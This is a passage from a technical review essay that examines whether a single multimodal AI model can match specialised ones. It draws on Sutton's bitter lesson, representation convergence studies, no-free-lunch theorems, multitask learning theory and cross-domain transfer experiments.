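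Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan as if the amount available to them were fixed, which would make expert knowledge one of the few ways to improve performance. If the price of computation halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much after a decade. A method that improves with more computation benefits automatically, while a hand-built one levels off, and its added complexity can make it harder to scale.

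Image recognition doesn't fit this account neatly. Sutton counts convolutional networks among the successes because they replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features. But convolution is also a human idea about space, and Sutton warns against building in "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". If he is right, a network with weaker spatial assumptions should outperform convolutional networks once it has enough data and computing power. The Vision Transformer seemed to confirm this when it narrowly outperformed them after large-scale pre-training.

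Smith and colleagues (2023) disputed that interpretation in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They pre-trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images, using up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips. After further training on ImageNet, the networks matched published results for Vision Transformers trained with similar amounts of computation, and the best reached 90.4% accuracy. The transformers' earlier lead may therefore have come as much from scale and training methods as from removing convolution.

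If both designs do equally well on images, the case for one general model holds, because engineers lose no image performance by choosing the design that also works on text. Sutton's stronger claim, that built-in knowledge eventually holds a method back, has less support, since assuming that neighbouring pixels are related did not visibly hurt performance even at 4 billion images. But the comparison is only a mild test of his claim, because both designs learn nearly everything from data and differ far less from each other than from the hand-designed detectors of earlier decades.

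Sutton's lesson applies less widely than his examples suggest. He picked cases in which general methods won, so they don't show how often such methods win. Two of them are board games, where a program can generate fresh data by playing itself. More computation can't supply new patients with a rare disease, so a good built-in assumption may stay useful there indefinitely. General methods also need assumptions, because the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that is better than all others on every conceivable problem. The lesson supports the case for a general architecture where data are plentiful. It has no bearing on whether one set of weights should cover several domains, because Sutton's winning programs for chess, Go and speech were all separate.

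### 3. Different kinds of data describe one world, so good representations converge

A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers it computes on the way to its output. A photograph of a lighthouse and the sentence "a lighthouse on a cliff" can both come from the same lighthouse, so a network that has learned enough from photographs and another that has learned enough from text might represent the world in the same way. Huh and colleagues (2024) called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If it is true, a network with separate weights for text and images learns much of the same structure twice, and shared weights could learn it once.

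Two networks don't use the same coordinates, so researchers can't compare their numbers directly. They compare which items each network places close together. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia, ran the images through a vision network and the captions through a language model, and looked up each item's k nearest neighbours in both. The score for item i is

s_i = |N_k^image(i) ∩ N_k^text(i)| / k,

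where N_k^image(i) is the set of the k closest items according to the images, N_k^text(i) is the set according to the captions, and ∩ picks out the items in both sets. With k = 10, if two of the lighthouse's ten nearest images belong to its ten nearest captions, the score is 0.2. Averaging over all items gives the alignment of the two networks. Random neighbours would score about k/n, where n is the number of items, or roughly 0.01 here. Huh and colleagues found that language models with better scores on language tests aligned better with vision networks.

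In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with many more items to choose from. On the original 1,024 pairs, a vision network and a language model scored 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. With 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008, or less than one shared neighbour for every twelve items. In a small collection, the closest match for a car may be any other car, so both networks pick it. With more items available, the vision network can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision networks, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the increase in items does not by itself explain the drop.

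Alignment between images and text stayed stable when k, the number of neighbours compared, was set at 1% of the collection. In a collection of 15 million items, that is 150,000 neighbours, enough to show a shared category but not a close match. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network group items into similar broad categories but organise the details differently. Stronger language models also aligned better only in this coarse sense, and their advantage vanished with a million items and k fixed at 10. Even on the original 1,024 items, recent language models with higher scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge did not align better, although the trend partly continued for two older tests of language prediction. In smaller experiments on sound and video, alignment at fixed k also fell as the collection grew.

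Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, also found that some similarity scores rise just because networks are larger, and that reporting the best match among many pairs of layers raises them further. To correct for this, they compared each score with the scores produced by pairing items at random. After this correction, the upward trend with scale largely disappeared from measures of global similarity but remained in measures based on neighbours. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises the result, larger models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours without agreeing on how far apart they are. Koepke and colleagues reply that these neighbourhoods also covered about 1% of the items, so the remaining agreement was coarse as well.

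Short captions may leave out too much for image and text networks to align closely. A ten-word caption doesn't include the angle of a car, for example, so no language model could recover it. Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet pictures. Longer captions improved alignment, but the gain stopped at between 100 and 250 words. At that point, agreement between image and text networks was 83–92% of the agreement between two vision networks on a measure that mostly reflects the strongest patterns of variation, and 51–58% on one that compares the full ranking of distances between pictures. The second measure gave 77–85% when applied only to pictures within one class, which is hard to reconcile with the simple view that the networks share categories but not details.

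A supporter of shared weights can accept most of this. Nothing makes separately trained networks learn the same details, but joint training could bring their representations closer, and a single network can store shared categories once while handling the rest separately. Partial overlap also leaves each modality with something to contribute, whereas complete convergence would weaken the case for training on many modalities. If text alone led to the same representation as images, images would add nothing that more text couldn't supply, and Koepke and colleagues note that some advocates of text-only training have drawn that conclusion.

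Of the four premises, only this one bears directly on the strong form of the weights claim, and the evidence for it is indirect. Similar representations in separate networks suggest that there is something to share, but testing whether sharing it improves performance requires measuring transfer.

### 4. Some tasks need several modalities in one context

Suppose someone watching a cooking video with an AI assistant asks aloud, "Why did she stop *there*?" The answer depends on the stress on the last word, when the person spoke, and what was on the screen just before. A pipeline of specialist models would send the speech to a recogniser and the video to a captioning program, then give both texts to a language model. Reka's *Rho-1* (2026), which announces a 19-billion-weight model for text, images, video and robot actions, argues that each handoff in such a system adds delay and that each specialist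 receives a narrow request without the full context.

| Handoff | What passes | What the next component lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser to language model | The words of the question | Tone and emphasis, and the time of each word unless the transcript includes it |
| Video captioner to language model | A description of the scene | Details that seemed unimportant before the question arrived |
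| Language model to image generator, if the user asks for a picture | A written prompt | The original frames and the rest of the conversation |

Information theory makes the loss precise. Let X be the original scene, Y the message that a specialist sends, and Z anything that a later component computes from the message alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. No amount of skill in the language model can restore what the caption left out. The model may guess correctly from general knowledge, but then its answer rests on what usually happens in cooking videos and not on this one.

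The same inequality applies inside a single network. Chameleon's codebook discards detail, and so does Gato's short context window. In practice, designs differ in how much each step discards and whether the question is available at that step. When words and video share one context, the question's tokens can attend to the video directly, while a captioner that runs in advance has to select details without access to the question.

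A well-designed pipeline can avoid much of this loss. The language model can send the question to the video specialist, have it re-examine a particular second, or pass on the original recording along with the transcript. Specialists can exchange vectors instead of sentences. Engineers can also replace one component without retraining the others, and plain-language messages let them see where a mistake arose.

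Follow-up questions help only if the language model can generate the relevant ones. If the cook stopped because of smoke at the edge of the picture and the caption omitted it, nothing prompts the model to produce one about smoke. Each exchange also takes time, which matters in a spoken conversation or when a robot is moving. Passing vectors instead of sentences preserves more information, but the receiving network has to learn to interpret them. Once engineers train both components together on a common loss, the pipeline is one network with specialised parts.

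In a single conversation in Reka's demonstration, Rho-1 draws a lighthouse, puts a box around it, animates the picture, turns the scene into a snowstorm and describes how the two videos differ. This shows what a shared context makes possible, but the demonstration includes no comparison with a good pipeline. The model can also still get details of that context wrong. Its written reasoning before the last answer described the first video as sunny "with falling snow", though the answer itself correctly placed the snow only in the second.

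This premise counts most against the system claim, at least for systems whose components exchange short messages. It gives the weights claim only limited support, because modalities can share a context without sharing all their weights. In Reka's diagram of Rho-1, for example, shared attention joins one stream of blocks for understanding to another for generation.

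## Whether theory rules out a learner for every domain

A group of theorems from the 1990s seems to rule out a general-purpose learner. David Wolpert proved the best-known one for supervised learning, which is learning from examples with known answers. Other theorems address the narrower question of whether learning many tasks together reduces the data each task needs.

### Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem

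Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, judges learners by their off-training-set error, which is their error on inputs that did not appear in training. Let X be a finite set of inputs, Y a finite set of labels, f the true function from X to Y, and d a training set with correct labels. A learner is any rule that turns d into a prediction for every other input. The theorem is that, for any two learners A and B and any training set d,

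E(C | d, A) = E(C | d, B),

where C is the off-training-set error and E is the average when every function from X to Y is equally likely beforehand. With two labels, both sides equal 50%, the error rate of blind guessing. With ten labels, they equal 90%.

Three inputs and two labels are enough to prove a small case of the theorem. There are 2³ = 8 possible functions from inputs to labels. We can write each as a string, so 011 gives label 0 to input 1 and label 1 to inputs 2 and 3. The training set contains inputs 1 and 2. Learner A guesses that input 3 has the same label as input 2, and learner B guesses the other label.

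| Labels of inputs 1 and 2 | Functions that fit | A's guess for input 3 | B's guess for input 3 | A is wrong if f is | B is wrong if f is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000, 001 | 0 | 1 | 001 | 000 |
| 0, 1 | 010, 011 | 1 | 0 | 010 | 011 |
| 1, 0 | 100, 101 | 0 | 1 | 101 | 100 |
| 1, 1 | 110, 111 | 1 | 0 | 110 | 111 |

Each pair of training labels leaves two possible functions, which differ only on input 3. Any guess is right for one of them and wrong for the other, so every learner with a fixed rule errs on four of the eight functions. Random guessing doesn't help, because a learner that guesses 1 with probability p errs with probability p on one function and 1 − p on the other, which averages 1/2. The same argument works for any number of inputs, because half of the functions that fit the training data give label 0 to any given unseen input.

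Averaging over all functions equally amounts to assuming that a fair coin decides every unseen label, so training data cannot help a learner predict those labels. Even cross-validation, a standard scientific practice, loses its advantage under this assumption. It holds back part of the training data and picks the method that predicts that part best. Wolpert compares it with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the method that predicts that part worst, and the two do equally well on average.

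The theorem requires a loss that counts every wrong label equally. Wolpert notes in a 1995 working paper that some learners are better than others under squared error. If the labels are 0 and 1, for example, a learner that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while one that always answers 0 or 1 averages 0.5. The theorem also requires that error be measured only on unseen inputs. Counted over all three inputs in the table, a learner that remembers its training labels has an average error of 1/6, and one that contradicts them does worse. Remembering labels rarely helps in image recognition, where a new photograph almost never repeats an old one exactly.

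### Why the theorem seems to require a learner for each domain

Many engineers and researchers have concluded from the theorem that each domain needs its own learner. If all learners are equal on average, a convolutional network that does well on photographs must do worse than guessing on some other functions. Its success must come from assumptions that suit photographs. Airline records or speech have different regularities, so the same assumptions may hurt performance there, and an expert should choose different ones.

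But the functions on which the network does badly need not belong to any domain that anyone cares about. Suppose that, in the miniature example, only the functions 000, 011, 100 and 111 ever occur. Learner A makes no mistakes on them, and B is wrong on all four. The theorem still holds, because A is wrong on the four functions that never occur.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) uses the uniform average over functions to show where a learner's success comes from, without claiming that all functions are equally likely in practice. He proves that a learner's performance depends on how well its assumptions match the actual distribution of functions. But he adds that knowing this distribution isn't uniform is not enough to choose a learner. In the example, if the world produced only 001, 010, 101 and 110, the distribution would be just as far from uniform,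 and B would be the perfect learner.

A related result covers optimisation, the search for the input that gives a function its best value. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that all search methods perform equally over a finite set of equally likely functions only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the inputs of any function in the set always gives another function in the set. They argue that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form such a set. A set of smooth functions doesn't, for instance, because shuffling the inputs of a smooth function makes it jagged.

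### The reply from compressibility

Anyone defending a general learner has to name a regularity that real domains share and show that the learner favours it. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) propose simplicity as that regularity. They measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs the data x. A very short program can output a million zeros, but a typical string of a million coin tosses needs a program about as long as the string itself.

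Almost all of the functions Wolpert averages over have no description much shorter than a full list of their outputs. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of n-bit strings can be compressed by k bits or more. So of all the ways to give binary labels to 1,000 inputs, fewer than one in 500,000 can be compressed by even 20 bits.

Nobody can compute K(x) in general, but any method of compression gives an upper limit. Goldblum and colleagues use a trained classifier p as the compressor. Whoever has the inputs X and the classifier can reconstruct the labels Y from a short list of corrections, and the better the classifier predicts, the shorter the list. For n examples,

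K(Y | X)/n ≤ CE/ln 2 + (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + c)/n,

where CE is the classifier's average loss (cross-entropy, in natural units), K(p) is the length of the compressed classifier in bits, and c is a small constant. Suppose a classifier that compresses to 20,000 bits has a loss of 0.2 on 100,000 binary labels. The corrections take about 29,000 bits, so labels and classifier together take about 49,000, against 100,000 for the raw labels. If the labels were coin tosses, the chance of saving that much would be below 2^(−50,000).

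Goldblum and colleagues found savings of this sort with small networks on most of the tabular datasets they tried, and with convolutional networks on two standard labelled image datasets. They also used the same inequality to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. When labels are random, the data have no short description, so with high probability no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing once the dataset is large enough.

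Their most relevant experiment for a general learner used convolutional networks on data that had nothing to do with pictures. They turned rows of tables, such as records of flight delays or clicks on advertisements, into small images with one pixel for each column. Neighbouring pixels in such an image have no special relation, so the network's main assumption is false. It still learned to predict the labels well, and its simplicity accounted for most of this. The argument uses a bound on the true error R(h) of a trained network h:

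R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((K_p(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where R̂(h) is its error in training, K_p(h) its compressed length in bits, and 1 − δ the probability that the bound holds. A network that compresses to 20,000 bits after training on a million examples has, with 99% probability, a true error at most 8.3 percentage points above its training error. The bounds that Goldblum and colleagues calculated came close to the errors they measured on new data.

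Language models are also biased towards simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from formulas of different lengths, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. Training on human text could explain this, so they also tested untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights. These also produced repetitive strings of ten symbols far more often than irregular ones. The bias therefore comes partly from the architecture, and training strengthens it.

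### How much the reply establishes

Wolpert had already answered a similar, earlier argument by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter. He wrote that a preference for short programs is one more assumption about which functions are likely, so it is consistent with his theorem. His logic is correct, and Goldblum and colleagues don't dispute the theorem. They object to its use as an argument against general learners, and write that it "should play no part" in discussions of which assumptions to build in. They base their case on evidence that real data are compressible and that networks favour compressible functions, which is the kind of match between learner and data that Wolpert requires.

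A learner can beat guessing in every domain and still fall short of a specialist in each. In the experiment with tables, a convolutional network learned despite a false assumption about space, but the assumption may still have hurt its performance. Two networks that both prefer simple functions can differ in which ones they find first, which matters most when examples are scarce, as in the Vision Transformer's results on 1.3 million pictures.

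A simple function can also be hard to learn. A good encryption program is short, but it is designed so that finding its rule from examples of its output is infeasible. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a transformer spends a bounded amount of computation on each input, so it cannot carry out many short algorithms that need more steps, and it fails on some simple recursive problems.

They propose handling both small and large datasets with one learner by allowing complicated functions but penalising them. In curve fitting, for example, they used a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grew with the square of each term's degree. It did at least as well as a low-degree polynomial when there were few data points, and at least as well as a high-degree polynomial without the penalty when there were many. They also combined GoogLeNet, a convolutional network that does well on small collections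 of pictures, with a Vision Transformer that does better on the larger ImageNet dataset. A weighted sum of the two networks' outputs, with a penalty for relying on the transformer, matched the better network in each case. But the combination contains two complete networks, so it is closer to a system of specialists than to a single general network.

The same is true of a learner that tries many designs and keeps the best. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that, even with 100 million candidates, a validation set of 20,000 examples measures the winner's error to within 3.4 percentage points, with a probability above 99%. This holds for any distribution of functions. It is consistent with Wolpert's result because the guarantee covers only the gap between measured and true error, and both would be about 50% if the labels were decided by coin tosses.

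### How related tasks can share the cost of learning

The theorems so far treat one task at a time. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2000) asks what a learner gains from many tasks that belong to one "environment", such as recognising each character in a script. Correcting for small shifts and rotations would help with every character. An expert could design that step, or the learner could learn it from examples of many characters.

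In Baxter's network, all tasks share a set of layers with W weights, which turn the input into k features. Each task has its own output unit with k + 1 weights. For n tasks, the network has W + n(k + 1) weights in all. The number of examples it needs grows roughly in proportion to its weights, and the tasks split that number between them. At a fixed accuracy, the number of examples per task is therefore at most on the order of

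m = k + W/n.

More generally, the number of examples needed per task has the form a + b/n, where a is the number needed to learn a task when the right features are known and b is the number needed to find the features. The table gives values for W = 1,000,000 and k = 100, with all constants set to one.

| Number of tasks (n) | Examples per task | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,100 | 1,000,100 |
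| 10 | 100,100 | 1,001,000 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 1,010,000 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2,000,000 |

Ten thousand separate networks of the same design would need about ten billion examples in total, 5,000 times as many as the joint network. If the tasks shared no layers, W would be zero in the formula and extra tasks would bring no saving. Baxter also proved a nearly matching lower limit for networks whose units output only two values. With substantially fewer examples than that limit, any learner would fail on some set of tasks.

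The shared features can also serve tasks the network has never seen, and each new task then needs only about k examples. Baxter's guarantee for this requires on the order of W training tasks, a million in the example, but far fewer have been enough in practice. In an earlier experiment by Baxter and Peter Bartlett, a network learned features with several hundred thousand weights from 400 Japanese characters, and those features worked for about 2,600 others.

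The formula describes how much data the network needs for its training results to carry over to new examples, but it doesn't guarantee that those results are good. If no set of k features suits both photographs and speech, the joint network will do badly on at least one of them, however many examples it receives. The formula also applies to the average over tasks, so the network can do badly on one task even when its average is good.

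### When more tasks guarantee nothing

*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) shows that joint learning can fail even when the same classifier is the best possible for every task. In the paper's setting, a learner has a few examples from each of N source tasks and must do well on one target task. The tasks never conflict, but they differ in how useful their examples are for learning the target.

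Hanneke and Kpotufe measure this with a transfer exponent, ρ. Call a classifier's excess error the amount by which its error exceeds that of the best classifier. A source has exponent ρ if, for every classifier,

excess error on target ≤ C × (excess error on source)^(1/ρ),

where C is a constant. If ρ = 1, a classifier that is nearly perfect on the source is nearly perfect on the target as well. If ρ = 2, an excess error of 1% on the source allows 10% on the target, leaving the constant aside. In terms of data, n source examples are worth about n^(1/ρ) target examples, so 10,000 examples with ρ = 2 are worth about 100. The relation can be lopsided. A hospital that sees many borderline patients can teach a great deal to one that sees few, but may learn little in return.

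The theorem applies when labels are noisy, each source has few examples and there are very many sources. Under these conditions, no algorithm that has only the data can guarantee a better rate than it would get from the target's own examples, because it lacks a ranking of the sources by their exponents. A few noisy examples from an uninformative source can look just like examples from a good one, and if uninformative sources are numerous, their noise swamps the useful information. A learner that is given the ranking can consider the closest source, the closest two, and so on, and keep a classifier that does acceptably on each of these pools. With enough sources, its error becomes as small as desired, even though the ranking contains no information about the correct answers.

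The theorem applies when each source has fewer than 2/β − 1 examples, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the noise. That means at most two examples per source with β = 0.5, and at most 18 with β = 0.1. It covers any number of examples only at β = 0, where labels can be close to coin tosses. Hanneke and Kpotufe leave open whether larger samples would let a learner learn the ranking from the data. At β = 1, where the best classifier is clearly more often right than wrong on every input, pooling all the data is nearly optimal. Pooling also works if a fixed share of the examples comes from informative sources.

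In a second result, Hanneke and Kpotufe construct just two tasks that share the same best classifier, yet pooling their data makes the trained classifier much worse on one of them. At β = 0, with 80,000 source examples and 100 target examples, a classifier trained on the pool has an expected excess error of at least 25% on the target, even though it does well on the source. Training on the 100 target examples alone would give an excess error on the order of 10%. A developer who mixes a large dataset with a small one faces the same risk, although a network that is given the task each example comes from has more ways to avoid it than the single classifier here.

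These results are consistent with Baxter's. In his formula, the number of examples needed per task never drops below *a*, however many tasks there are, and each task fits its own output weights to its own examples. Hanneke and Kpotufe consider a stronger goal, in which adding sources keeps reducing the error on one particular target while that target's own data stay fixed.

### One network for unrelated tasks

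Baxter's tasks have something in common. Agarwala, Das and colleagues (2021), in *One Network Fits All?*, ask instead whether one network can learn tasks that have nothing in common, or whether the mixture itself makes learning harder. They compare a monolithic formulation, in which one network receives all the data, with a modular one, in which someone separates the data by task beforehand. Each input to the monolithic network consists of a task code c and the data x. The function it has to learn is

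g(c, x) = I₁(c)f₁(x) + I₂(c)f₂(x) + … + I_k(c)f_k(x),

where f₁ to f_k are the k tasks and each I is a switch that equals 1 for its own task's codes and 0 for all others. The network has to learn the switches as well as the tasks. Agarwala and colleagues proved that a wide network with one hidden layer can do this with ordinary gradient descent, provided that the tasks are smooth functions and the switches are easy to approximate with smooth ones.

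The amount of data needed to learn several tasks together depends on how difficult the switches are. If the codes form well-separated clusters, it is the sum of the data needed for each task, multiplied by a factor that grows polynomially with the number of tasks and the accuracy required. The paper's introduction gives only the sum and omits this factor. In experiments with clusters of points in 50 dimensions, each with its own rule for labelling the points, the network's error rose only slightly as the number of clusters increased.

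Learning takes more data when the network must make a series of decisions to identify the task from its code. Suppose each code consists of d yes-or-no attributes, and a decision tree of depth h picks the task by checking one attribute after another. Learning then takes about d^h times the sum of the data needed for the separate tasks. With 20 attributes, a tree of depth two multiplies that sum by 400, and a tree of depth five, which selects among 32 tasks, multiplies it by 3.2 million. Agarwala and colleagues show that growth of this kind is unavoidable if a standard conjecture in learning theory is correct. The modular formulation avoids it because whoever separates the data by task has already worked out which task each code selects.

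Telling modalities apart should usually be easy, since image patches and subwords enter a network in clearly different forms. Telling apart tasks within a modality can be harder if it depends on several details of a long instruction. Agarwala and colleagues also tested a more complicated function of this sort, database queries that return the sum, minimum or maximum of the entries that meet up to five conditions. One network accounted for 92% to 95% of the variation in the answers, with no clear decline as the number of conditions grew.

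They also conclude that if the brain learns somewhat as these networks do, the amount of data needed to learn many tasks can't by itself explain why the cortex has specialised areas. Modular designs may still have other advantages, such as being easier to interpret and using less energy by running only part of the network for each input.

### What the theorems leave to experiment

Wolpert's theorem refutes the architecture claim only if "every domain" includes every conceivable function. It does not settle whether one design can match specialised ones on equal data in the domains people care about. Goldblum and colleagues give a reason to expect a general design to learn something in each of those domains, but the size of any remaining gap has to be measured.

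Agarwala and colleagues' result removes one objection to the weak form of the weights claim, that unrelated tasks must spoil each other's learning. For the strong form, Baxter's formula implies that joint training helps when several domains can share features that take many examples to learn, but it can't show whether photographs and speech have such features. Hanneke and Kpotufe's theorem gives reason to doubt that adding domains always helps, especially when each contributes only a little noisy data.

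None of these results settles what happens in a network of fixed size. Baxter's formula gives how much data a network needs, but not how large its shared layers must be to serve every task well, and Agarwala and colleagues allow the hidden layer to be as wide as their proof requires. A real model has a limited number of weights and a limited training budget, so learning one domain may leave less of both for the others.

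## How much learning in one domain helps another

The usual way to find out whether different domains share useful features is to train one network on a domain alone, train another on the same domain plus data from elsewhere, and test both on the original domain. Transfer is the difference between them. If L is the error on the domain of interest, A its own training data and B the other data, then

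transfer from B to A = L(A) − L(A + B).

If a speech recogniser gets 30% of words wrong after training on speech alone and 25% wrong after training on speech and text, adding text has cut its error rate by five percentage points. If the error rate rose to 35% instead, transfer from text to speech would be negative.

This difference means little unless the two runs are otherwise alike. As in Aghajanyan and colleagues' test for synergy, both networks need the same amount of target data and the same number of weights. Both also need careful tuning, because a badly tuned baseline can make the alternative look better than it is. Computation is harder to equalise, since adding B means either training for longer or spending less time on A. Training for longer suits someone who has run out of target data but can easily get other data. Keeping total computation fixed tests whether spending some of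 it on B is better than spending it all on A.

Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, found that training small transformers on images or sound did not help them predict text. They trained models on 165 gigabytes of text, images or sound, or on equal mixtures of these. Replacing half of the text with images or sound made the model only slightly worse at predicting text, but this comparison is misleading because networks this small lose little when they lose half their text. A model trained on just 33 gigabytes of text predicted text better than one trained on 82.5 gigabytes of text and 82.5 of images or sound.

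### Joint training on eight tasks

Kaiser and colleagues also trained copies of MultiModel on single tasks and compared them with the version trained on all eight. The table gives the share of output tokens that each version predicted correctly on development data.

| Task | Trained alone | Trained on all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 23% | 41% |
| English–German translation | 71% | 72% |
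| Parsing | 97% | 98% |
| ImageNet | 67% | 66% |

Speech recognition, which had little training data, gained the most from joint training. Its perplexity fell from about 300 to about 80, which is still poor. Parsing improved more than the table shows. The network writes out a parse tree as a long string of tokens, and one wrong token makes the whole tree wrong. It got 11.7% of trees completely right when trained on parsing alone, 12.7% when trained on parsing and ImageNet, and 14.5% when trained on all the tasks.

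Kaiser and colleagues were not surprised by the gain from training on all the tasks, because the translation data contain so much text. The same explanation could apply to speech, where the network also has to write English sentences. It may have learned more about English without learning anything new about sound. The gain from training on ImageNet is harder to explain, since photographs contain no grammar. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that the two tasks share some basic computations. But the gain was one percentage point, and they report no repeated runs that would show how much of it was chance.

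The comparison also favoured the joint model. Each of its two mixture-of-experts layers had 240 experts, while those of the single-task models had 60. All the models activated four experts at a time, so the joint model had far more capacity for about the same computation per token. Eight workers, one per task, updated the joint model's shared weights, while each single-task model had one worker for a similar number of steps. All runs used the same training settings, which may not have suited a small speech dataset. A fairer test would train the speech model alone with 240 experts and its own settings. On ImageNet, the joint model did slightly worse despite its extra experts.

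These gains are also over weak baselines. MultiModel scored 21.2 on English–German translation and 30.5 on English–French, on a 0-to-100 scale that measures overlap with human translations. The best systems of 2017 scored 26.0 and 40.5. The benefit of transfer to a weak network may disappear once engineers improve that network in other ways.

### Gato's held-out tasks

Reed and colleagues tested whether Gato's training helped it learn new tasks. They removed four tasks from the training data and used a smaller version of the network, with 364 million weights. They trained one copy on all the remaining data, one only on data from the same domain as the new task, and one only on images and text. A fourth copy started from random weights. They then fine-tuned each copy on a limited number of demonstrations of the new task. Prompting the network with a demonstration would have been simpler, but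 an informative one did not fit into Gato's context window.

| New task | Best starting point | Effect of training on images and text only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright | All data, followed by same domain | None |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | All data, with same domain close behind | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in a simulated 3D world | Same domain, with no further gain from other data | Helpful |
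| Boxing on Atari | Random weights | Worse than random weights |

In the pole and assembly tasks, the network receives measurements such as joint angles but no images, so training on photographs could not help much. The images in the apple task look fairly natural, and Reed and colleagues suggest that the network had learned something useful for it from captioning photographs and answering questions about them. They attribute the boxing result to how different the game looks from the rest of the data.

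The boxing result doesn't fit a simple rule that training on related domains helps, because one of the copies had trained on other Atari games and still did worse than random weights. Games in the same benchmark can share little that a network can use. On the pole and assembly tasks, training on the full mixture worked better than training on the same domain alone. Training on only images and text gave no benefit, so the extra help probably came from other control tasks.

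Transfer was much larger when a new task closely resembled an old one. All of Gato's robot data showed an arm stacking a red block on a blue one. After Reed and colleagues fine-tuned Gato on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded in 60% of attempts with a real robot, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch on the new task. Gato's fine-tuning also included some simulated demonstrations of the new task, which may account for part of the gap.

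### Language models with frozen weights

Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, made a bolder claim about transfer from text. They froze the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2, a language model, and trained only an input layer, an output layer, the position signals and some scaling factors inside each block. For image classification, the trained parts made up less than 0.1% of the weights. Because attention was frozen, the network had to combine different parts of a picture using weights learned from text.

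The frozen model roughly matched transformers trained from scratch on seven tasks, including recalling strings of bits, classifying images and recognising types of protein structure. It scored 38.4% against 38% on ListOps, a test of nested operations on lists of digits, and 12.7% against 9% on the protein task. It did worse on a version of the CIFAR-10 image set that presents each picture one greyscale pixel at a time, scoring 38.6% against 42%.

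Lu and colleagues' controls suggest that only part of this came from language. On handwritten digits, a frozen network with random weights scored 91.7%, one pre-trained on text scored 98.0%, and one pre-trained on a memory task with strings of bits scored 97.8%. A network whose random weights had the same mean and spread as GPT-2's in each layer reached 97.2%, so much of the benefit on digits came from having weights of a suitable size. On the ordinary version of CIFAR-10, however, that network scored only 56.5%, below both standard random weights (61.7%) and the language model (68.2%).

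The comparison with training from scratch was also unequal. The main CIFAR-10 score was 72.1% for the frozen model and 70.3% for the fully trained one, but the frozen model had 36 layers and the fully trained one had three. Lu and colleagues kept the fully trained models small because larger ones were unstable or overfitted. They also used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for nearly all their own runs.

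In *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the tasks with a 12-layer network. They tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, chose the best on validation data, and ran each setting three times. They also fixed faults in the ListOps data that had cut long problems short and removed closing brackets.

| Layers trained | Starting weights | ListOps | Digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, single pixels |
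|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly frozen | Random | 38.9% | 98.0% | 61.8% | 44.2% |
| Mostly frozen | Language model | 46.1% | 98.5% | 66.3% | 54.7% |
| All | Random | 57.6% | 98.7% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| All | Language model | 56.3% | 99.0% | 77.7% | 67.8% |

Fully trained networks did better than frozen ones on every task. Lu and colleagues had used a learning rate of 0.001, just below the point at which fully trained networks collapsed. When they unfroze all of GPT-2's layers without changing the rate, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 68.2% to 32.9%. Rothermel and colleagues reached 77.7% with the same kind of network and a better learning rate.

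Some transfer from text remained after the correction. Starting from a language model raised accuracy by 5.8 points on images split into single pixels and by 0.3 points on digits, and made no clear difference on the other two tasks. Experience with long sequences seems unlikely to explain the larger gain. Each image in that task becomes a row of 1,024 tokens, but ListOps problems run to 2,000 tokens and showed no clear benefit. Rothermel and colleagues leave open which properties of a task make pre-training on text useful.

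### Compression without further training

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so the results reflect both what the network had already learned and what it learned from the new task. Compression can test a model on a new modality without changing its weights. If a model gives the next symbol probability p, arithmetic coding can store that symbol in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions produce smaller files. For example, a greyscale pixel normally takes eight bits, but it takes about four if the model gives the correct value a probability of 1/16.

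In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained mainly on text, to compress a gigabyte of patches from greyscale photographs and a gigabyte of recorded speech, both in pieces of 2,048 bytes. According to the paper's detailed results, Chinchilla compressed the photographs to 48.0% of their original size and the speech to 21.0%. The abstract gives lower figures, 43.4% and 16.4%. PNG, a standard image format, reached 58.5% on the photographs, and FLAC, a standard audio format, reached 30.3% on the speech.

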